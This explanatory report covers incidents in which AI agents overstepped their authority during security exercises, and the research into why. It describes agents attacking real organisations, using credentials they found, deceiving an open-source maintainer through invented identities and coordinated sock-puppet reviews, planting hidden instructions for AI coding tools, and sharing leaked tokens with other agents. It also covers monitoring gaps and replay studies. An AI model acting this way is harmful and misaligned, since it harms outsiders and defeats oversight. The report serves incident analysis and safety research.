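# Which conditions let AI agents act outside sanctioned limits, and what safeguards each condition calls for

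## What does it mean for an AI agent to act outside its sanctioned limits?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions without a person directing each one. People use agents to write software, sort email and make bookings, and security researchers use them to measure how well a model can break into computer networks. An agent's scope is the set of targets, tools and actions that whoever assigns the task has authorised for it, explicitly or implicitly. An unsanctioned action is one that falls outside this scope and that no person asked for.

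In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each acknowledged that agents had acted against real organisations or people during security exercises. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The causes lay partly in the models and partly in how people had set them up: what the agents could connect to, what their instructions left out, which filters were off and who was monitoring them.

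### From prompt to action

A language model on its own only produces text, and a program around it turns some of that text into actions. The program sends the model instructions and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a mailbox. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next call. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents, describes this loop as observing, planning, calling tools, recording results and starting again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or steps.

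Writers on agents often use "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for the program around the model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use "scaffold" for the part that plans and proposes the next action, and "harness" for the part that determines which data, tools, permissions and outside connections the agent gets. The distinction is useful because a proposed action has no effect until other software carries it out, and a check can be placed just before that happens.

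Most agents also hold credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that online services use to identify users. An agent that manages someone's mail typically uses that person's login, so the mail service can't easily tell the agent from the owner.

In a case that ABC News reported in Australia and that Lu and Bengio retell, a man asked his personal agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent examined the interface that other programs use to send commands to the gym's booking system, and found that the system did not check whether a requester had the right to cancel another person's reservation. It then tested this weakness on a live booking by removing the person at the front of the waitlist, which moved its user up to third. He had not told it to remove anyone. He immediately asked it to reverse the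 cancellation, but it could not.

The man had asked only whether the agent could move him up, so describing the weakness would have answered him. The cancellation went beyond his question, and the agent's loop gave him no chance to approve it.

### Reach, instruction and authority

It is easy to confuse what an agent can access, what people have told it, and what it has authority to do. The gym agent could access strangers' bookings, and its instructions did not mention them, but it had no authority to cancel them. Its user could not have given it that authority, because the bookings belonged to other people.

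An agent looking for a way into a practice target might find a working password in a public file. It can use the password to log in, and its instructions may be to find some hidden data, with no rule about passwords. Neither fact gives it permission to enter the account, because the system's owner has not agreed to it. In May 2026, in tests run by the security firm Irregular, Google's Gemini model took credentials from public code repositories and used them to enter the protected systems of two real organisations. It also guessed a password at a third. Raftari, who had only press reports and Google's statements to go on, writes, "The availability of a credential did not confer authority to use it."

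Google says Gemini stopped each time, but only after it had gained access. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, also said the model had believed the sites were within the scope of its test. That belief would not make the access authorised, but it would affect which safeguard is needed. A clear list of targets would help an agent that had misread its scope, but would do much less to stop one that had read it correctly and carried on.

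Older software mostly avoids this problem by matching what an account can do to what it is allowed to do. An administrator decides which accounts may open which files, and the system refuses the rest. Agents, however, get much of their authority from ordinary sentences, which are vague and depend on context. Raftari points out that a working network connection does not show that an agent has permission to use it, and that a written statement of scope does not constrain a program until someone turns it into routes, identities and permissions. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives the examples of a research agent that may inspect code but not contact the project's maintainer, and a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order.

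An agent's instructions can also be wrong about which systems it can reach. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. The agents treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into three organisations.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measure whether an agent completes a task separately from whether it oversteps its authority. They describe each task by an "authorization contract" (*I*, *C*, *O*), which consists of the user's instruction *I*, a set of completion criteria *C*, and a set of actions *O* that lie outside the assignment. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in *C*, and it oversteps if it performs at least one action in *O*. In one of their examples, a user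 lets an agent diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix, so it both completes the task and oversteps.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models on 286 such tasks, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped their limits in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so completing a task is no sign that an agent stayed within its limits. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden action directly damaged safety or privacy and in 20.8% of runs where it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

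Agents went beyond what the user authorised in about one in five of the paper's tests. The test tasks were based on 44 documented cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each task put pressure on the agent and deliberately left the forbidden action possible. The figure therefore measures how often agents overstep when they are tempted and nothing blocks them. It doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that a user who delegates any five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The true rate in the tested situations could also be higher, because the count covers only actions on a list drawn up in advance.

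Definitions also differ in how serious an action must be to count. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA define a "control incident" as *significant* uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which an operator sets the task's scope or maintains human oversight. An agent that deletes a few promotional emails when its user asked only for suggestions has overstepped by Zhang and colleagues' standard, but it has probably not caused a control incident.

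Both definitions accept that a limit can be implicit, and disputes are likely over such limits. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an episode in which agents under test attacked real people and projects. In it, the institute conceded that it had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access). It explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have given it. The objection that an agent cannot break a rule it never received has some force for borderline uses of the internet, but very little for the worst conduct in the episode, in which an agent invented identities to deceive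 a software maintainer who had no part in the test.

### Misuse, hijacking and unsanctioned action

An AI agent's action is unsanctioned when the user wanted something legitimate, nobody tampered with the material the agent read, and the agent chose a harmful route itself. Misuse and hijacking can cause the same damage, but in both cases a person directs the harm. In misuse, someone asks the agent to do harm, for instance by breaking into a company. In hijacking, which security specialists call prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file, and the agent reads and obeys them while working.

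In the US agencies' definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A footnote classes the results of prompt injection, and of models that someone has deliberately backdoored, as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The distinction makes sense for investigators, who need to know whether to look for an attacker, but it changes little for the affected organisation. A single incident can also involve both categories. One of the agents in AISI's tests tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to pick up. The agent's action was unsanctioned, and any tool that obeyed the instructions would have been hijacked.

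Safeguards designed for one category only partly work for another. A misuse classifier is a separate model, run by the provider, that blocks requests or outputs it classifies as harmful, such as cyberattacks. It can stop an unsanctioned cyberattack, because attack code looks much the same regardless of who wanted it. It probably wouldn't have blocked the gym cancellation, because a single booking command doesn't look like an attack.

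Defences against hijacking treat outside text as untrusted, so they miss cases where an agent oversteps because of its own planning. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that these are different weaknesses. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the material contained a malicious injection and in 23.5% when it contained only the ordinary pressures of everyday delegation. All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, although the difference was not significant for one of them. The gap may only reflect heavier training against injections, which the experiment cannot rule out. Either way, a good score on injection tests is poor evidence that an agent will keep to its task when nobody is attacking it.

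Limits on an agent's access depend less than other safeguards on why the agent oversteps. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent access only to what its task needs, and restricting its network connections to a list of approved addresses, behind a monitored gateway. The list blocks a forbidden address whether a criminal, a planted sentence or the agent's own plan led the agent there. But access limits can enforce only the distinctions they can express. Permission to delete mail, for example, also covers deletions the user does not want. A clear statement of scope can help with this, but not against a malicious user, who writes the instructions.

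### Exercises that call for an attack

Most of the incidents that the laboratories and AISI disclosed began in security tests, which come in two common forms. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver must find a hidden piece of data, the flag, usually by exploiting a weakness in a program or server. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, and an attack on one may take many linked steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), an AISI post on an Anthropic model, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The model was also tested on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

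It is unusually hard to stay within scope in these exercises because breaking into a server, ordinarily a sign that something has gone wrong, is the assignment. Raftari observes that the same exploit is legitimate against the simulated target but illegitimate against a real service. Only the target's identity separates the two cases, and that can be hard to determine from inside the exercise. In both the Anthropic and the Google tests, a fictional target shared its name with a real organisation.

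Testers still remove safeguards for these exercises because they want to know the most that a model can do. If a provider's filter stops the model halfway, the result reflects the filter as much as the model and gives little warning about an attacker who gets around the filter. AISI therefore had the developers' classifiers switched off, which it can do as a trusted testing partner, and allowed internet access so that conditions would resemble those of a capable human attacker. AISI described both choices as common practice in the field. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time and adds that it no longer is.

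A tester can remove a model's classifiers and still keep it on an isolated network, though isolation makes the test less realistic and limits the agent's ability to download tools. Removing both the classifiers and the isolation takes away two barriers just when somebody has asked the agent to attack something. Overstepping rates from such tests are also weak evidence about products on sale, which normally run with their classifiers on.

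### What makes a condition an enabling one

An enabling condition is a feature of the set-up whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented the unsanctioned action, made it less likely, or led to it being discovered or stopped sooner.

The gym's booking system would have prevented the cancellation if it had checked who owned the reservation. An instruction to ask before changing anything would probably have made the cancellation less likely. Earlier discovery would have made almost no difference, because the user objected immediately and the booking was already cancelled. Early discovery helps most when the action can be reversed or when worse steps would have followed.

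A condition can pass the test without being enough on its own to make an agent overstep. AISI ran its whole exercise with internet access and no classifiers, and agents overstepped in only 10 of 122 runs. The same two conditions were present when agents attacked real targets, which Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found "entirely unsurprising". The model also matters. In the Anthropic incidents, an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped on reaching the same conclusion.

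The conditions that let agents act outside sanctioned limits fall into three groups, which call for different safeguards. Some give an agent a reason to cross a limit. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe, falsely, that no solution existed within its scope. Correcting the prompt removes that motive but does not block the agent from crossing the limit. Other conditions, such as open network access, disabled classifiers and usable credentials, make crossing a limit possible, and barriers address these whatever the agent's motive. Weak monitoring delays discovery. AISI's security team noticed the suspicious traffic after the fact through general monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran. A monitor that could block actions would have counted partly as a barrier. Unstated scope is harder to classify, but it fits best with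 the motives because it removes a reason not to use an existing route, rather than opening a new one.

The counterfactual also needs a safeguard that works. "'No internet access' is not a control," Raftari writes, and the OpenAI incident supports this. The company had isolated its test environment except for a service that installed software packages, and agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the public internet. If an environment has no connection at all, agents can't contact the outside world, and investigators need no experiment to show it. A single incident is not enough to show that clearer instructions or a solvable task would have made an action rarer. For that, investigators have to run the same task many times with and without the change.

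## What happened when AISI tested agents with open internet, no classifiers and no live monitoring?

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran what it regarded as a routine cyber evaluation to compare a new cyber range with one it already had. Agents built on seven models attempted the two ranges 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at people unconnected with the exercise.

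### The set-up

Each agent worked in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. These machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools. No agent therefore had to escape from anything to reach the outside world. The providers' misuse classifiers were also off. Willison was most surprised that the agents had no network sandbox.

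AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it had planned to restrict agents to a list of approved addresses, but the work had been in a backlog since April because AISI prioritised building harder ranges. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and now concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

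The instructions named no forbidden uses of the internet, so they did not make up for the missing controls. Nobody followed the runs as they happened. AISI's security team watched for unusual traffic, but traffic reveals much less than an agent's actions and reasoning do.

### An attack on the wrong project

In the most serious episode, a single agent running Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target will later install. Anthropic offers this model only to invited organisations for defensive security work. AISI's timeline of the attempt, which Willison reproduces, covers 34.5 hours.

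The agent first tried the exercise's intended methods and failed, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). It then noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a public website for storing and sharing code. It searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise's fictional setting and found a project with a matching name. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record on the agent's own machine. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent concluded that if it corrupted one of these developers' software, a machine in the simulated network would install the corrupted version and let it in.

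Anyone can propose changes to an open-source project like this one, but a maintainer, who runs the project, decides whether to merge them. The agent submitted a pull request (a proposed change) that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. According to The Hacker News, if the maintainer had merged it, the malware would have compromised the software's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installer. This would not have helped the agent, because the project had no connection to the range.

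The agent also tried to influence people directly. It researched both developers and wrote to them under invented identities. It sent them files in five transfers. Two contained malicious code, and in the other three the agent tried to persuade a real person to merge the change. It also posted a false bug report with hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read it.

One reader of that report found its code suspicious and ran it in a container, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. This briefly gave the agent control inside the container. The agent set up a program there to collect login credentials but never retrieved any. The reader then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. SC Media, a security trade publication, later identified him as Sinan Can Demir.

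The agent denied the accusation, replaced the malicious code and rewrote the record of its earlier changes. It then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". According to the reasoning summary that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to wait a few minutes between posts so that they would not look coordinated. Insurance Business' *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* adds that one account posed as a German engineer. Demir checked his reading of the code with a chatbot and stood by it. AISI did not tell him until weeks later that he had been arguing with an AI agent. The maintainer rejected the change.

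It is harder to establish whether the agent knew these people were real. The Hacker News reports that it once ruled out attacking a public software library because doing so might cause real harm. A few messages before opening the pull request, it judged that GitHub was "genuinely real". Yet it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. AISI's first analysis relied on summaries of the model's reasoning, which may not reflect what determined its actions. For its follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI had access to the full reasoning text and replayed the episode with altered evidence. The paper concluded that the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often invalid.

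What the agent believed is disputed, but much depended on it. The agent had an open internet connection and no list of permitted targets, so it had to work out for itself which people and systems were part of the exercise. When it got this wrong, nothing in AISI's set-up protected the people affected.

### Accounts left for other agents

In a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent placed a malicious installer in 145 GitHub repositories, where projects keep their code. The installer ran in at least 53 containers belonging to GitHub's automated update service. The Hacker News reports that AISI found no sign that the code escaped the containers, and that GitHub considers it expected behavior for code to run there.

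The same agent publicly posted its access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Agents in three other runs found the token and used it. One of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the first agent ran on another company's model. The first agent left the token in place and wrote instructions for the others on how to behave when using the account. GitHub eventually suspended the account.

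AISI classes this as collaboration between independent agents. Accounts differ on why the token was public. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the leak as a way to let other agents reuse the account, whereas The Hacker News says it happened because the agent was controlling its own attack through GitHub. The written instructions are better evidence of cooperation than the leak, because they make sense only if the agent expected others to read them.

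Under either explanation, the set-up had a gap. AISI had put each agent in its own machine, but all of them could read and write on the same public website, so they could affect one another's runs without breaking out of their machines.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also opened accounts with six outside network providers and got past four CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to block automated programs. It then put a malicious server on the public internet to attack a machine in the range. The agent was allowed to attack that machine, but the attempt failed because of how the agent had configured the server. Four Mythos 5 runs similarly exposed attack tools to the internet, iTnews reports. In these cases the agents attacked a permitted target but overstepped in the services and methods they used. This is considerably less serious than deceiving a maintainer, but AISI's total includes both.

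### How often did agents overstep?

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. It cautions that most came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The total also depends on what counts as a single action, since creating a fake account and posting a message from it could count as one or two. The share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action is a better measure of frequency.

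Even that share is uncertain when there are few runs. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. If *k* of *n* runs contain an unsanctioned action, then *p* = *k*/*n* is the observed share, and the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Applied to AISI's counts, the formula gives these results:

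| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All runs | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looks substantial. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but this assumes that the runs were independent and the conditions alike, and neither assumption is safe here.

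AISI designed the exercise to compare two ranges, and The Hacker News points out that AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. Some runs also had the faulty prompt that made the task seem unsolvable. If one model received this prompt more often, or had more attempts at the harder range, its rate could be higher for reasons unrelated to the model.

The runs also influenced one another. An agent that finds a working account and instructions for using it has an opportunity that the first agent had to create. GPT-5.6 Sol's only affected run was one of those that used the leaked token, so it was not independent of what Mythos 5 had done. Because of these links, the 43 runs provide less information than 43 independent runs would, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

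Mythos 5 may still be more prone to this conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues later tested both models on the same simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 again attempted attacks on outsiders more often, which is much stronger evidence than the incident.

The other five models, which AISI did not name, never overstepped, but this is weak evidence that they are safer because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. By the same Wilson calculation, a model that never oversteps in nine runs could still have an underlying overstepping rate of up to 30%.

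### Discovery and containment

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The supply-chain agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

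AISI responded quickly, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Infobae reports that the supply-chain agent's session ended because its allotted time ran out. If so, AISI's shutdown did not end the most serious attack, although it would have prevented further attempts in any runs still under way.

The alert also depended on the agent using Tor, which stands out in a research system. An ordinary connection to GitHub could just as well be an agent downloading a tool, which AISI had permitted. AISI had to review all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, to find out what else had happened. It has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of older evaluations, containing nearly four million messages, for similar conduct it might have missed, according to iTnews.

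AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for review.

### What limited the damage

AISI says it has found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm. Some actions had effects outside the test, including the code that ran in Demir's container and the time he and the maintainer spent dealing with the agent. The supply-chain attack failed mainly because Demir distrusted the code and isolated it before running it, and because the maintainer refused to merge the change despite pressure from accounts that appeared to belong to several people.

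One of GitHub's ordinary precautions also helped. GitHub doesn't run automatic checks on a first-time contributor's change until someone approves them, and The Hacker News reports that the checks on the agent's pull request never ran. The rule applies to every first-time contributor, so it worked without anyone having to recognise that this one was an AI agent.

The sandbox deserves less credit. It kept the agents out of AISI's other systems, but none of them tried to break out or attack those systems, so the incident did not test how well the sandbox would have resisted a determined agent. AISI accepts that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The same behaviour by the agent could have led to a different outcome if a maintainer had been less careful or if no outsider had happened to examine a pull request.

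### Did the test conditions cause the attacks?

AISI's public account lists four contributing factors. The agents were persistent and willing to try routes nobody had intended. The task was difficult, and the faulty prompts sometimes made it appear impossible. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation. The instructions also lacked explicit limits. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards.

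These explanations are plausible, but AISI did not compare runs with and without internet access, classifiers, live monitoring or a clear list of limits. The incident therefore shows that the combination of conditions was enough to allow agents to attack outsiders, but not how much each condition contributed. AISI identified no unsanctioned action in 112 runs of the same exercise.

A complete block on internet access would have prevented the attacks on outsiders. A partial restriction might have let the agents download tools while preventing them from creating accounts or posting messages, depending on which services it allowed and what the agents could do there.

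The incident provides almost no direct evidence about what the classifiers would have done. On the day AISI disclosed the attacks, Anthropic stressed that the models had been working without their normal safeguards, in a statement that Shivam reproduces in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. Anthropic later claimed that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true, but flagging an action does not necessarily stop it, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its normal safeguards work.

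A separate incident involving Mythos 5 gives some reason for caution about such claims. Anthropic's own analysis found that one of its after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the conduct, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions seem justified. Järviniemi and colleagues cite this as a warning about relying on what a model writes. The finding concerns a different event and only one kind of monitor, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about the AISI attack, but it does mean the claim needs to be tested on the actual transcripts.

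AISI emphasises that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. But the tested configuration may be closer to ordinary use for Mythos 5 than for most models. iTnews reports that the version supplied to invited organisations also lacks the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Those organisations may still have network limits and supervision that AISI's agents lacked.

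Live monitoring could have shortened the attack, though it could not have removed the agents' reasons for overstepping. An effective monitor would have had many hours to intervene, and several of the agent's steps, such as inventing a reviewer, were suspicious even for a hacking exercise. But it is uncertain how effective a monitor would have been. The Hacker News reports that AISI acknowledges permitted and forbidden actions can both look like offensive cyber operations. A monitor would therefore need to distinguish targets that belonged to the range from those that did not.

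The faulty prompt is the only suspected cause that AISI's account shows varying between runs. Some agents overstepped even when they had the information needed to solve the task as intended, so the fault was not necessary for overstepping, though it could still have made it more common. Estimating its effect would require the overstepping rates in runs with and without the fault, and reason to think the two groups were otherwise similar.

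The effect of the missing instructions is even harder to judge, because none of the runs included the specific prohibitions that AISI later said were missing. An agent that had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise might still have obeyed a rule against contacting anyone on GitHub. A rule against contacting "real people" would probably have helped less, since the agent could have decided that the maintainer wasn't a real person.

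A larger experiment could separate these influences, but it would need many more than the 43 runs of Mythos 5 that AISI had. Suppose removing one condition halved the model's overstepping rate from 21% to 10.5%. Researchers would need roughly 190 independent runs with the condition and another 190 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They also cannot responsibly repeat a real attack on outsiders hundreds of times, so AISI and Anthropic used simulated replays to study why the agent had continued.

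## Why would an agent go beyond its task at all?

An open internet connection lets an agent reach a stranger's computer, but it doesn't explain why the agent would attack it. Most of the agents in AISI's exercise had the same access and kept to their task. To look for the reasons, AISI randomly varied the features of a task over hundreds of thousands of runs. Both AISI and Anthropic also restarted models partway through recordings of the 2026 incidents to see which changes made the models stop.

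### Twelve features, varied at random

In April 2026, three months before its own incident, AISI published *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes models act against their users' intentions. The study ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in 11 invented situations, mostly office work. In one, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can bury a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it.

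The researchers varied 12 factors independently. They call six strategic, because these would matter to a system pursuing goals: whether the model has a stated goal, whether its goals conflict with those of the people around it, whether someone plans to replace or restrict it, whether people will review its actions, whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning is supposedly private. The other six are instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult someone, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the labels that mark the model's reasoning text.

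To separate the effects, they fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of an unsanctioned action. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For factors *F*₁ to *F*₁₂,

odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂))

Here *b* is the baseline for a given model and situation, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. Changing one factor multiplies the odds by the same amount, called the odds ratio, whatever the settings of the others. The researchers used a Bayesian analysis, which began with no strong assumption about any effect and updated on the data. They reported, for each effect, a range that contains it with 95% probability.

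Giving a model a goal multiplied its odds of overstepping by roughly 1.5, and so did a conflict between its goals and people's. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 10% rate of overstepping to about 14%, and a 50% rate to 60%.

Instructions also had large effects. The most influential non-strategic factors were telling a model not to do things people would disapprove of and telling it whether to act alone or consult someone. Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behaviour on average, and between 30% and 70% for many individual models. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* cautions that choosing different factors might have changed this split. The researchers found no overall trend with capability, although more capable models seemed somewhat more sensitive to conflicts over goals.

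The team typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of these situations, and had to rework them to produce some. Such reworking can make a factor look more influential than it is. If researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour, almost any other change might have had the same effect, because they had tuned the scenario to one particular arrangement. The team reduced this risk by testing its adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

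The study did not vary whether a task was solvable, how long a model could work on it, or whether the setting looked simulated. Those conditions stood out in the security incidents, and most of the evidence on them comes from the replays.

### Tasks that an agent cannot finish

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises, including three it had disclosed in July. In two of the four, the agent's assigned target became unreachable. One exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while an internal research model was still working on it. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own access by giving the target a network address that another machine was using. Both models looked for another route and ended up in strangers' systems.

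Opus 4.6 had first tried to quit with a command meant to abort the task, but a configuration error kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

Anthropic tested the effect of giving the research model a way to exit its task by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with edited text. The researchers added an instruction that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When restarted at the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns in every replay. When restarted later, while it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. An exit therefore seems to work best before a model has begun to pursue an alternative.

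Another replay suggests that an exit matters even for a model that avoids real targets. The researchers gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. It interpreted the evidence correctly and left the real targets alone, but each time it began to search for other targets that might be simulated. It could eventually mistake a real target for a simulated one.

An easy exit could also lead a model to abandon work it could have finished. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training for episodes of biased reasoning, and 18.6% of those it flagged involved an invented excuse to give up. Requiring a valid reason to exit should help, but Anthropic does not report how often the exit led models to abandon solvable tasks.

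Testers can also make sure that a permitted solution exists and that the target will stay available for as long as the agent may work. Both incidents with a missing target are good reasons to do this, but there is little experimental evidence on how much it helps. In their later simulations, Anthropic and AISI used tasks that were impossible within scope or that began with a record of failed attempts, and neither reports results for a solvable version of the same tasks.

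An agent can also overstep without first failing for a long time. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python developers install software. It settled on this plan within the first 70 of its almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic thinks a package upload may even have been the intended solution to the exercise.

Large budgets are the least tested of these conditions. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Testers have a reason to allow such long runs, since AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes how capable it appears. A longer run gives an agent more chances both to try something outside its scope and to notice the problem and stop.

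The research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of the runs would still be going after 120 actions. Anthropic adds that the decisions may not be independent, in which case some runs might never stop. Neither organisation reports a test that changed only the budget.

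### Scope that nobody wrote down

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope or limited where the agent could look for the flag. The omission mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7, which took about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it.

Opus 4.7 usually identified the company as real rather than simulated, answering yes 89% of the time when researchers interrupted replays of the attack to ask whether it was a real company. It also claimed authorisation 75% of the time, usually on the grounds that it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. Its reasoning questioned who owned the site, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. Yet when the researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

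Anthropic then edited the record at the point where the model found the company, to see which information changed its behaviour:

| Information added | Any action against the company | Attempts to change data, bypass a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
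| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it was. Evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect, and a single sentence from the operator stopped it completely. These results are the best evidence that a written scope would have helped in one of the incidents.

Mythos 5 was less responsive, and its response depended on when the reminder came. Anthropic inserted a message near points where the model had taken harmful actions, saying that only the systems, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. When the message was the last thing in the record, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The figure fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the message, and to 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic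 saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely, and calls it a "momentum effect".

A scope statement at the top of a prompt may therefore have much less effect by the time an agent, hundreds of actions later, considers leaving the exercise. Repeating the limits during a run would make sense, especially when the agent first contacts a new system. However, the experiment may understate the value of an early statement, because the reminder came after the model had started down a harmful path. A clear scope at the outset might have kept the model from forming the plan.

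Written limits alone have not kept Mythos 5 within scope. In AISI's later simulations, each scenario specified the target that was in scope, but Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. A scope statement should still list the permitted systems and accounts, exclude everything else, and cover what the agent should do if the target disappears. It must also be accurate, because the false claim in Anthropic's prompts that there was no internet access gave agents a reason to treat real websites as copies.

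### Signs of a simulation

Security exercises usually take place in simulations, so an agent that finds a realistic website has some reason to suspect it is a replica. Mythos 5 held to this explanation long after it had become implausible. When scanners run by real security companies installed its malicious package, it described them in its reasoning as scripted parts of the exercise.

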